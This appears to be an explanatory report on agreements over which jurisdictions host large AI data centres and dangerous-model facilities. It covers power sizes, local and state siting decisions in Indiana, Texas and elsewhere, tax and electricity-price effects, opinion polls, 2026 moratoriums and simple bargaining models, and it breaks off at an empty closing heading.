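# Agreements on which jurisdictions host large AI data centres and dangerous-model facilities

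## What it means to allocate hosting by agreement

Allocating hosting by agreement means deciding which jurisdictions will have large AI data centres, or sites that hold dangerous AI models, on terms those jurisdictions accept and could have refused. The host is the jurisdiction where the facility is located, which may be a town, a US state or a country. The terms can take the form of a contract between one company and one county, a quota (a ceiling, floor or share of total capacity for each jurisdiction), a compact (a binding agreement between US states), a competition in which willing places bid, or a treaty.

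Governments have used most of these methods before to site nuclear waste, hazardous waste and high-containment laboratories. AI facilities differ in that many places have competed to get them and many are now trying to keep them out, sometimes within the same county. The question is when a jurisdiction accepts such a facility by agreement, and whether the agreement lasts.

### What an AI data centre is

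A data centre is a building full of servers, with the power supply, cooling and network links that keep them running. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the largest ones through satellite images and permits, counts a group of buildings as one AI data centre if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), share a hardware owner or operator, and run chips specialised for AI. A campus of a dozen halls therefore counts as a single data centre.

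The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, a developer builds a model by running vast amounts of data through thousands of chips at once. Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train one version of its Llama 3 model. In inference, the finished model answers users. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) likens training to a large and fairly steady industrial load, because the chips run at or near full power for days or months. Within seconds, though, a training site's power can drop towards an idle level of 20–25% while the chips wait for one another, and then jump back. Power demand from inference follows users' daily and weekly patterns, and an operator cannot delay a request until the grid has power to spare.

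Because the chips in a training run must stay synchronized, a developer cannot easily move the run elsewhere once it has begun. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) rates inference as only moderately portable too. Training sites are also fewer and larger than inference sites. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) gives a few dozen sites for training, at hundreds of megawatts to 10 gigawatts each, and hundreds for inference. Ten gigawatts is far more than the largest project now under construction on Epoch AI's list, which will reach about 2.3 gigawatts.

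Sources disagree on whether inference has to run near its users. According to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), operators commonly put inference sites in or near cities to shorten delays. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* finds that distance hardly matters for language models, because a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model needs something like 10 seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Epoch AI makes an exception for uses such as self-driving cars and video games. Its calculation looks right for the big language-model campuses, so a town that asks for better terms is competing with every other place that can supply the power, near or far, although few places can supply a gigawatt.

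### Size in megawatts

Floor area is a poor measure of a large AI data centre. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a policy brief for the Rockefeller Institute of Government, gives the usual threshold for a "hyperscale" data centre as 100,000 square feet and 5,000 servers. Planners in St. Joseph County, Indiana, drafted a ban on hyperscale data centres that set the threshold at 1 million square feet, ten times as much. Some members of the county's plan commission thought the definition needed more work, according to WVPE's *Planners say data center ban too vague, hurts growth* (2026).

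Power capacity works better, partly because power is what developers find hardest to get. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres in the United States will need 20 to 30 gigawatts (GW) by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of US generating capacity, but about half of France's power generation and 90% of Britain's. Power also limits siting within countries, since a region with plenty of electricity may lack spare grid capacity where a large campus would connect.

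The size of a data centre is usually given as IT power, the electrical capacity its computing hardware needs, excluding cooling, in megawatts (MW). Amazon is building a campus for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, near New Carlisle, a small town in St. Joseph County. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked it first in the world in early November 2026, at about 1,037 MW, with 1,925 MW planned by 2028. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI's newer listing puts Colossus 2, a Memphis site owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, ahead at 1,246 MW.

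The companies do not publish these figures, so Epoch AI infers them from visible cooling equipment or chip counts. It thinks about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Cooling and other overheads add 20–50% to the power a whole site requires, and average consumption is 60–80% of capacity.

Power also measures what the host has to supply, which is not quite the same as computing capacity. New Carlisle has more power than OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas (824 MW), but less computing capacity (the equivalent of 818,000 H100 chips, compared with just over a million at Abilene). The two sites would therefore rank differently under a quota in megawatts than under one in computing capacity.

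### Dangerous-model facilities

A dangerous-model facility is a site where people train, test or store models that a developer or a government judges able to cause severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a weapon or break into vital computer systems. Such sites overlap only partly with large data centres. A huge campus may hold only ordinary models, and a site that just stores or tests a dangerous model may need a small fraction of the power used to train it.

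Few sites, if any, yet have that status in law. Scott writes that officials in the United States mostly treat data centres as industrial or commercial buildings, subject to zoning, building codes and utility rules, and that no single federal statute governs their siting. The nearest thing to a federal category is based on size and cost. Executive Order 14318 of July 2025 offers faster federal permits to projects that need more than 100 MW of new load for AI training, simulation or synthetic data, or that involve at least $500 million of capital spending. Neither criterion depends on how dangerous the models are. Epoch AI points out that outsiders often do not know who is using the chips in a finished data centre. A town might therefore host a dangerous-model facility without knowing it, and could not bargain over the danger until someone told it what was inside.

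### Three levels of host

Local, state and national governments each have their own ways to approve or block a site. In the United States, local governments decide on zoning and special permits. States regulate electric utilities, issue many of the environmental permits and grant tax exemptions. The federal government controls its own land and enforces national environmental law.

The St. Joseph County council has approved one large data centre rezoning and refused another. In May 2024 it voted 6–3 to rezone 900 acres of farmland at Granger for a data centre, over heated objections from residents, according to WVPE's *County Council OKs rezoning for data center on Granger farmland* (2024). Microsoft is now building there. In December 2025 the council refused another developer's proposal for 14 buildings on about 1,000 acres near the Amazon campus. Parrott (2025), in *Council denies rezoning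 for data center near New Carlisle*, describes an eight-hour meeting that ended at about four in the morning, and 95.3 MNC's *New Carlisle data center rezoning proposal turned down* (2025) gives the vote as 7–2. The following September the council asked for a ban on any more data centres in the unincorporated county. In November the plan commission voted 7–0 to recommend against the draft, and the council has not yet settled the wording.

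Indiana's state government has consistently supported data centres. It exempts them from sales tax, and WBAA's *Nearly a third of Indiana counties have moved to restrict data centers* (2026) describes Governor Mike Braun welcoming large developments such as Meta's $10 billion project in Lebanon. But by October 2026 at least 50 of the state's counties, more than half, had restricted data centres, according to IPM's *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers* (2026). The restrictions were 32 moratoriums (temporary halts), 14 ordinances that regulate data centres, and four outright prohibitions. Some of these are fairly mild. A few of the moratoriums last only six months, and an ordinance with conditions may well be the start of an agreement.

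A state can also block a data centre that a town wants to host. In October 2026 Indiana's utility regulator approved a $737.3 million plan to supply electricity to a 390 MW Google project in Monrovia. If it had refused, the project would have lacked that supply even with local support.

The US government has mostly supported hosting data centres. The 2025 order opens federal land to them and speeds up permits. A national moratorium has so far only been proposed. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026, would stop construction until Congress passed laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI.

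### What counts as an agreement

Most data centres have been sited by a developer's choice rather than by agreement. Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, reviews what developers weigh. Grid capacity comes first and fibre-optic connections rank nearly as high, followed by flood and earthquake risk, water, tax incentives, quick permits and the cost of land. If the land already has the right zoning, the local council may have nothing to decide. Agreement begins when the host has a real decision to make and uses it to settle terms. A rezoning vote alone is a borderline case because the host has consented, but without a contract or enforceable conditions the developer owes it little beyond obeying the ordinary law.

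A government can also impose a site. Bryan Tanner, president of the St. Joseph County Council, told WVPE for *St. Joseph County leaders debate two-year data center moratorium* (2026) that Indiana's legislature had narrowly failed that year to pass a bill that would, under certain conditions, have taken land-use decisions on major projects away from local governments. A county that lost the decision might still receive money, even a generous amount, but it would not have agreed to host. Indiana's counties can refuse data centres because state law leaves them the decision, and the legislature could change that law.

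A government can use export controls to deny a country advanced chips and so stop it from hosting a large AI data centre. This doesn't require the country's agreement or the choice of another host. If the government instead supplies the chips in return for promises about security or use, the two governments have made a bargain that belongs with hosting agreements.

Some arrangements are harder to classify. In March 2026 seven technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, promising to pay for the power and grid upgrades that their data centres need. The pledge falls outside the definition because no host is a party to it, it does not determine where data centres are built and, as Scott notes, it is not legally binding. A tender among willing states, such as the European Union's for AI gigafactories, meets the definition. Although the states do not choose the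 winner themselves, each one that enters has accepted the terms in advance and could have stayed out. However, a state's consent covers only its own level of government, so a national government can win a tender and then find that the locality refuses the building.

### Location and control

The hardest case is a country that hosts a data centre but does not control the computers in it. International law gives a state jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and, under the nationality principle, over its own companies abroad, so one data centre can be subject to two or more governments. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to find out how often this happens. They collected public information up to the third quarter of 2024 on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, and recorded which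 companies operated them.

US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, which the researchers used as a proxy for computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US share by value was 56%. Domestic operators accounted for 11% of value across all projects. These figures are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, or 36% of the value, and some countries, including China, disclose little. Even so, the gap between 18% and 48% suggests that more expensive sites are more likely to have an American operator.

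Legal jurisdiction alone does not give a government control, as Richardson and colleagues stress. Whether a government can obtain data or stop a particular use depends on its enforcement powers, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also points out that many systems are available remotely through cloud services, so their location does not determine who uses them. A country that accepts such a site has made a hosting agreement, but it may gain only a building and an electricity customer unless the terms cover who operates the chips, who may use them and whose orders the operator must follow.

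The host does keep control of the land, which gives it more leverage as construction goes on. Epoch AI puts the cost of construction and computing equipment for Stargate Abilene at $32 billion. If relations sour, a company can remove the chips but not the halls and substations. This exposes it to hold-up, in which the host demands better terms after the company has spent money it cannot recover. The host's side runs a similar risk when a utility builds for one very large customer. Google and the utility say that Google will cover the whole cost of supplying the Monrovia project, but critics of the plan fear that other customers will pay for $74 million of transmission upgrades.

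## What a host gains and what it bears

Different governments receive the gains and bear the costs of hosting an AI data centre. Property tax mostly goes to the county or town, sales tax exemptions cost the state, and higher power prices can reach households several states away. A data centre can therefore leave a town better off and its state worse off, or the reverse.

### Jobs and taxes

Construction brings many jobs, but few of them last. *State Responses to Data Center Growth* (Miller, 2026), a briefing for the National Conference of State Legislatures, puts employment at up to 1,500 people during construction and about 10–20 afterwards. The studies Ma reviews report more permanent jobs, from dozens to a few hundred. They also find that total private employment rose by 3.5–5% over five to six years in counties that got their first large data centre, although the benefits were weak or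 negligible in rural counties.

Job forecasts for a project often come from input–output models. The modeller estimates how much of the project's spending stays in the area and converts it into direct jobs, then adds jobs at suppliers and jobs that depend on workers spending their wages. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that the total can be much larger than the number of direct jobs. The total also doesn't subtract jobs that the same land and workers would otherwise have supported.

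Property tax is probably the best financial reason for a town to host a data centre. According to Ma's review, it sometimes covers a large share of the local budget and lets the local government cut its tax rates. Miller counts only five states that offer partial property tax abatements for data centres.

States give up more tax revenue. Miller counts 37 states with special incentives for data centres, and all 37 offer an exemption from sales and use tax. Eleven also exempt the electricity that data centres use. In some states the cost approaches $1 billion a year. But an exemption loses the state money only if the data centre would have come without it, which is hard to establish afterwards.

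### Power prices

Until 2024, data centres may have lowered household electricity rates in the United States. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that a 10% increase in a state's data centre capacity reduced average residential rates by about 0.4%. Their explanation is that much of a power system's cost is fixed, so a large new customer spreads that cost over more kilowatt-hours. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, the power industry's research institute.

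Developers may simply prefer states where power is getting cheaper. To address this, Watten and colleagues used the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947 to predict where data centres would go. This works only if, after controlling for population and GDP, the old highway plan affects today's power prices only through data centres. That is debatable because highways also attract other industries. Watten and colleagues also warn that supply shortages could reverse the effect.

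That seems to have happened in the region served by PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and wholesale power market for 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM holds capacity auctions, in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July 2026 auction to data centres, and $29.4 billion over the last four auctions. Data centres' effect on capacity charges accounted for $11.11 of the $114.50 cost of a megawatt-hour of wholesale power in the first half of 2026. Utility Dive (2026) gives a similar figure for the first seven months, $10.48, and notes that this excludes any effect on energy and transmission prices.

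PJM (2026) points out that customers will not pay the whole $16.4 billion, because some buyers have their own supply or contracts at other prices. Monitoring Analytics also takes a side in the dispute, since it wants data centres to buy their capacity in a separate auction. Still, its figures suggest that the cost is large and arrives early. Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the data centre costs in the December 2025 auction came from sites not yet built. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the market monitor and state ratepayer advocates urged PJM to postpone its next auction until it took data centres out of the forecast.

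Texas may face a similar rise. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, simulated the Texas grid in 2030 with all 371 announced data centre projects, which total 38.9 GW. Household power costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in summer, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The estimate ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather they used. Higher wholesale prices accounted for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for the rest. Building gas plants next to the data centres cut the increase to 0.92 cents. Developers may not build everything they announce, so this is a high-growth scenario.

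Zhou and colleagues also simulated adding 5 GW of demand at each of six places in turn. Without new infrastructure, the power shortfall was over 500 times larger at Childress, in a poorly connected part of the grid, than in Houston. But when the simulation included new power plants and transmission lines, the average wholesale price across Texas rose by $4.1–4.6 per megawatt-hour wherever the demand was added. A Texas town that turns a data centre away will therefore avoid the noise, but will probably pay much the same for power if another town in the state accepts it.

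The same can happen across state lines. Phillips's blog post *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* describes a complaint to federal regulators by the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's utility customers. In the case, which is still open, the office claims that PJM's rules charge Marylanders for $2 billion of transmission investment driven by data centres, hardly any of which are in Maryland.

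The evidence that hosting data centres strengthens the local grid is mixed. Using US county data from 2010 to 2024, Ma finds that a 2.7-fold increase in data centre floor area is associated with about 2 to 3 MW more new generating capacity, while a large campus needs hundreds of megawatts. In the Northeast, the association is negative. A host that wants new power plants or lines would do better to write them into the agreement.

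### Water, noise and land

Data centres' water use is small nationally but can strain local supplies. Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, found that cooling at ten US sites would evaporate between 0.2% and 134% of the local utility's maximum daily supply on the busiest day. Nationally, data centres may account for only 0.6–1.1% of US public water withdrawals by 2030.

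The peak matters so much because a data centre's highest water demand can be 6 to more than 30 times its average, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 times for other users. Even with a full reservoir, a utility can't meet that peak if its treatment plant and pipes are too small. Lebanon, Indiana, expects to spend six years expanding the town's water system before Meta's campus there can draw its full supply. A developer can use air cooling instead, as Google chose to do in Uruguay after a drought and public opposition, but this generally takes more electricity.

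Noise and land are harder to price. Ma's review lists both among the reasons for local opposition, along with exhaust from backup generators. Some of the studies it covers find that house prices rise after data centres arrive, but a county average can hide losses for the nearest residents. Bills in Illinois and Kansas, both on Miller's list, would compensate neighbours whose property lost value.

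### Compute, influence and exposure to attack

National governments have reasons to host that hardly matter to a town. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that a country with data centres on its soil can tax them, inspect them and keep running its military and intelligence models if a foreign supplier cuts it off. It also argues that even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing capacity could give a country some of the leverage that oil producers have, provided it could credibly threaten to take that capacity offline.

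The main gain from hosting is insurance against losing access to computing power, since in normal times a country's firms can rent it from abroad. This argument is about the future, and there is little evidence for it so far. The insurance is worth less if a foreign company operates the site, because the models still need updates from abroad. A country that used its data centres as leverage might also find nobody willing to build another one there.

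Hosting can also make a country a target. Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates. War insurance in the Gulf costs $5 million per $100 million of cover, 19 times the prewar price, according to one estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

### The acceptance condition

A jurisdiction that looks only at its own interests should accept a facility if

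B + T ≥ C + p × D

where B is the benefit it receives, T is any extra payment for hosting, C is the cost it bears in normal operation (including forgone tax), p is the probability of a serious accident over the life of the facility, and D is the damage that such an accident would do within its borders. The table applies this to an invented data centre, with p set at 1%. The state's figures include the town, and the country's include both.

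| $ million | Town | State | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits (B) | 90 | 200 | 700 |
| Payments (T) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Costs (C) | 70 | 260 | 300 |
| Expected accident damage (p × D) | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Balance | +10 | −80 | +200 |

The town gains because its property tax revenue exceeds what it loses in land and quiet, but the state loses because it gives up $150 million in sales tax and its households pay more for power. The country gains because the $150 million is a transfer to a domestic company rather than a loss, and access to computing power outweighs higher electricity bills in other states. If the town's water system needed another $20 million of work, the town would also refuse to host.

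An agreement is still possible, because the rest of the country gains $280 million and could cover the state's $80 million shortfall and still be $200 million ahead. The hard part is getting the people who gain to pay, especially when their gains are spread over many states.

The condition counts only local damage. A fire at a site that holds dangerous models would harm the town, but if someone stole a model and used it to attack computer systems, most of the victims might live elsewhere. A town could therefore reasonably accept a site whose expected harms worldwide exceed its benefits.

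### When nobody wants to host, and when everybody does

Suppose a facility is worth 4 to each of two states, A and B, wherever it stands, but places a burden of 6 on its host. Each state either offers a site or refuses. If both offer, the developer chooses between them by coin toss, and if both refuse, the facility isn't built. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff.

| | B offers a site | B refuses |
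|---|---|---|
| A offers a site | 1, 1 | −2, 4 |
| A refuses | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

A does better by refusing to host whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore refuse and end up with nothing, although they would gain 2 in total if either one hosted. An agreement has to specify which one hosts and how much the other pays. If A hosts and B pays it 3, each ends up with 1.

Now suppose the facility is worth 10 to the host and nothing to the other state. Each state can charge full tax or offer a tax break of 4. The developer chooses the state with the lower tax, or tosses a coin if they are equal.

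| | B charges full tax | B offers a tax break |
|---|---|---|
| A charges full tax | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A offers a tax break | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here each state does better by offering the break, so both offer it and end up with 3 each instead of 5, and the developer keeps the difference. If they can keep raising their offers, the winner may give away almost the whole 10. Limiting the bidding requires an agreement, perhaps a compact against subsidies. Competition has some merit when one state has much more to gain than the other, because that state can afford to bid more and will probably get the facility.

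US states have used tax breaks to compete for data centres for years. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Data Centers and Their Energy Use* counted more than 190 state bills on data centres in the first 11 months of 2025, about nine times as many as in 2024. Roughly 50 offered tax incentives or other benefits. At least nine of the bills that became law included inducements, and Arkansas, Kansas, Kentucky and Minnesota were among the states that extended or increased their tax exemptions.

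Some states are now cutting back their tax breaks. Iowa limited its exemption for new data centres to 10 or 15 years, and Florida raised the minimum size to qualify from 15 MW to 100 MW. In February 2026 Miller listed bills to repeal the sales tax exemption in Maryland, Georgia, Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, while Colorado and Rhode Island were considering new exemptions. In the second game, a state loses the data centre if it is the only one to drop its tax break. Legislators are proposing repeal anyway, which suggests that some of them no longer think a data centre is worth the current tax break.

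Tax incentives are an expensive way to gain permanent jobs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that typical state incentives are worth $338 million to the developer of a 100 MW data centre over its life. Only 17 states require a minimum number of jobs in return, and the strictest requires 50. Even with 50 jobs, the incentives come to about $6.8 million per job.

### What delay costs the developer

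Speed may be worth more to a developer than tax breaks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a new 100 MW data centre in each of ten countries. It covers construction, chips, power, staff, taxes and revenue over 12 years, plus the site's estimated value at the end. The model assumes that the owner is a large technology company that pays from its own cash, initially earns $10 an hour for each Nvidia GB200 chip, keeps the chips 70% busy and replaces them every four years. The results average a case in which the site runs on its own gas generators until it gets a grid connection and one in which it waits for the grid. The model discounts future cash at about 6% a year after inflation.

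On these assumptions, the US data centre is worth roughly $10 billion. The table shows the model's estimate of how much each setback would reduce that value, and the loss per megawatt calculated from that estimate.

| Change | Loss ($ million) | Loss per MW ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | 543 | 5.4 |
| Six-month delay | 353 | 3.5 |
| Three-month delay | 178 | 1.8 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 | 4.4 |
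| State tax incentives removed | 338 | 3.4 |

A year's delay costs about $15,000 per MW per day. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the analysis is similar for larger sites, so a year's delay to a 1 GW campus would cost around $5.4 billion.

These losses limit what a developer should pay for a quick agreement. If the agreement reliably saved three months, it would be worth up to $178 million, more than twice what the state in the invented example needed. If it cut the chance of a one-year delay from 50% to 10%, it would be worth 40% of $543 million, or about $217 million ($2.2 million per MW). A state that could reliably save a developer six months could withdraw all its tax incentives and still leave the developer slightly better off.

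Paying for a fast permit gains a developer little if it then faces a moratorium or a demand for more money, so it makes sense to tie the developer's payments to construction milestones and to the host keeping its commitments.

In practice a town can probably get much less than the ceiling. Its council controls zoning and some permits, but the biggest delay for most projects is the grid connection, which typically takes one to three years in the United States and up to seven in Northern Virginia. Developers also seek permits at several sites at once, according to an industry operator whom Phillips-Robins and colleagues interviewed, so losing one site may delay them by much less than a year.

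The estimate is rough. At a 6% discount rate, receiving $10 billion a year later lowers its present value by about $566 million, close to the model's $543 million, so most of the cost of delay seems to come from the $10 billion valuation and the discount rate. The valuation depends heavily on the future price of computing power. A 5% rise in revenue would raise the valuation by about 8.5%, more than a year's delay would lower it. The model also discounts by whole years, so an extra month of delay can appear to raise the project's value by pushing the purchase of chips into the next year. This is why the six-month figure is more than half of the one-year figure.

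The model may understate the cost for companies that develop their own AI, because it leaves out what they would lose by training their next model later than their rivals. It may also understate the cost for companies that have already bought chips, which lose value while they sit without power.

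## Why communities and states refuse data centres

Most Americans oppose having an AI data centre near their homes, and in 2026 many councils and some governors acted on that opposition. Few have banned data centres permanently. More often they have paused permits for some months while officials write rules, which leaves room for a later agreement. Better terms might win people over, depending on what they object to.

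### Opinion polls

In a March 2026 telephone survey of 1,000 US adults, 71% opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence" (Gallup, 2026). 48% were strongly opposed, and 27% were in favour. The margin of error was 4 percentage points. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% in the years Gallup has asked.

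Other polls show different levels of opposition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) covers two surveys taken about four months apart. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked 3,200 adults nearly the same question as Gallup. *Data centers set to eat up 20% of US power by 2035* (Evans, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey for the property company Redfin.

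| Survey | Date | Oppose | Favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2026 | 71% | 27% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | 49% | 21% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 61% | 14% |
| University of Virginia | Published June 2026 | 65% | Under 20% |
| Redfin/Ipsos, in Evans | Reported July 2026 | 47% | 38% |

Gallup and Annenberg surveyed people at about the same time in the spring, yet their figures for opposition differ by 22 points. Much of the gap probably arises because Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, as 25% did in the summer, while Gallup offered no middle option. The 12-point rise between Annenberg's two surveys is better evidence than any single figure, because the same organisation ran both. The Redfin survey is the outlier, and it also found younger people more supportive, whereas Annenberg found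 the most opposition (70%) among adults under 30.

Majorities of both Democrats (69%) and Republicans (54%) opposed data centres in Annenberg's summer survey. Gallup found no meaningful differences by income or education, or between city and country, so a developer can't count on poorer or more rural places to be more welcoming.

### Local burdens and objections to AI

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports the reasons people gave in a web survey in April. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centres use, with water and energy at 18% each. About a fifth named quality of life, including traffic and the loss of land for other uses, and a similar share named costs such as higher utility bills. Pollution, including noise, was mentioned by 16%. Most of the remaining answers concerned AI itself. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs and only 13% tax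 revenue, although few of the jobs last and property tax is often a town's main financial gain.

People discussing data centres online give more weight to how officials and developers choose sites. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) used a language model to classify 798 Reddit posts about data centres, then grouped the arguments against the centres. Resource use made up 42.8% of these arguments, and complaints about secrecy and the siting process made up 34.2%. Reddit users are not a representative sample of the public, and the study counted news of a rejected project as opposition, which may inflate the second figure. Still, secrecy is a plausible grievance where officials sign non-disclosure agreements with developers.

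A developer can pay for water mains, build further from houses, compensate neighbours, and publish its plans earlier to answer complaints about secrecy. But these measures don't change AI's effect on jobs or security elsewhere, so people who object to AI itself have little reason to drop their opposition.

Annenberg's results suggest that local burdens matter more than views of AI. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points while views of AI hardly changed. The share of people who expected AI to affect the country badly over the next decade was 39%, compared with 42% in the spring. People who use AI often are much less pessimistic about it than people who never use it (29% against 54%), yet they oppose local data centres almost as much (60% against 64%).

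An exit poll from the November elections suggests otherwise. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* reports that voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose a local data centre, while those who think it will help society are more open to one. Both results can be true, because people can use AI every day and still think it harmful. Dislike of AI may well affect who objects, but it doesn't explain why opposition grew so quickly between spring and summer.

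The University of Virginia survey asked the 2,642 people who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% said they would need more than $1 million. Some of them may object to AI, and others may put a very high price on their surroundings. The question was hypothetical, so respondents lost nothing by naming a large sum.

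### Local bans and statewide pauses

Local governments moved first. By August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had acted to pause data centres (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). At least 18 cities and towns in Colorado have done so, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (2026), and Longmont has also capped data centres' energy use. In a typical case, the council of Denton, Texas, unanimously approved a 90-day pause on 1 December to give city leaders time to strengthen their ordinances.

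On 3 June, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres. *Data Center Legislation*, a survey of the new rules by the law firm McGuireWoods, describes it as the first such ban passed by voters in the United States. A developer facing a 90-day pause can use the time to prepare a better offer, but no offer would let it build in Monterey Park unless the city repealed the ban.

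Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in the spring. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April because of how it would affect a $550 million redevelopment of an old industrial site in the town of Jay, and the legislature failed to override her. But she later signed a law that bars data centres from the state's business development tax incentives, and set up a council to work out a long-term policy. The veto shows one weakness of a statewide ban, since it can stop a project that would benefit a particular town.

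New York became the first state to impose a moratorium. In June both houses of its legislature passed a one-year halt to permits for data centres that would draw more than 20 MW. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill. Instead, on 14 July she issued Executive Order 62, which stops discretionary environmental permits for one year for data centres above 50 MW. Meanwhile, the state's Department of Public Service is to study the effects on power, water and air, and another agency is to draft a Community Investment Framework to guide towns in negotiations with developers.

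Data centres account for about 90% of the 474 GW of new power requests in Texas, according to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had signed a 20-year tax exemption for large data centres in 2015, ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the state's main grid. ERCOT, the grid's operator, had to collect information on each project's power and water use, tax breaks, ownership and effects on neighbours, and no further project could move forward until ERCOT finished the audit. KERA News' *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists the exceptions: sites already under construction with an approved connection, sites that generate all their own power, and the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid.

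Abbott closed one of these gaps on 21 September, when he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to issue no permits to data centre projects until ERCOT had completed its review. Sites with their own gas plants need air permits from the commission, so this second pause also applied to them. In October, campaign groups noticed that the commission was still approving some construction permits, and the commission then shut down its automated filing system.

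On 3 November Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat whose campaign had called a temporary moratorium "a scam" and predicted that he would lift it right after the vote. Ten days later, his office told the commission that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). Permits resumed by 16 November. One soon went to a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

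ERCOT had not published any findings. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a reprint from the Texas Tribune, reports that 93% of 465 projects had answered ERCOT's questions. ERCOT plans to report on 10 December and discuss the results with the state's utility regulator on 17 December. Its hold on new grid connections continues until then. Abbott's office has ended only the pause on environmental permits.

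### The November elections

Hinojosa has promised to impose a new moratorium as soon as she takes office in January and keep it until the legislature passes protections for residents. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that she wants the law to require union labour and ban non-disclosure agreements. Republicans still control the state Senate, so she will need a deal with them.

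Several other winners made similar promises. In *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026), the data company Cleanview counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause on data centres. These states have 158.6 GW of planned capacity, or 41% of the US total. Texas (88.4 GW), Ohio (21.9 GW) and Georgia (20.2 GW) account for more than four-fifths of that capacity.

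Politicians' pledges on data centres vary. In Ohio, Amy Acton supports a moratorium until data centres meet conditions such as paying all their utility costs and supplying their own energy, but she has not said whether she would impose it by executive order. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms wants to pause all new construction. In Colorado, governor-elect Phil Weiser wants regulation but is open to tax incentives for places that are losing coal plants, provided nobody forces a data centre on a community that doesn't want one.

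The consultancy Rystad Energy expects pauses to delay very little capacity. Developers have announced 300 GW for 2027–2030, and Rystad expects them to complete 121 GW. If Hinojosa's moratorium lasts until new rules take effect in September 2027, it will delay about 3 GW, or 2.5% of the expected total. If the pauses last a further year, they will delay more than 10 GW, though most of that would be running by the end of 2030. Without a new pause in Texas, the delay would be about 1 GW nationwide.

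Cleanview counts all planned capacity in the nine states, including projects that may never go ahead, whereas Rystad gives speculative projects little or no weight. Rystad finds that only 16% of the planned capacity it expects to be built still needs approval. About half of what developers plan for 2027–28 is already under construction. Thomas also expects pauses rather than bans, and notes that the 56.7 GW under construction nationwide is less exposed.

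Rystad's figure is the better guide to how much computing capacity the country will have, but it assumes that agencies issue approvals about two months after a pause ends. If they take six to eight months, the figure rises from 3 GW to 7 GW.

Delaying 3 GW of data centre capacity by six months to a year would cost developers roughly $11 billion to $16 billion at the Carnegie model's rates. A pause can therefore give a state considerable bargaining power over particular companies while hardly slowing national growth.

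### Do the projects go elsewhere?

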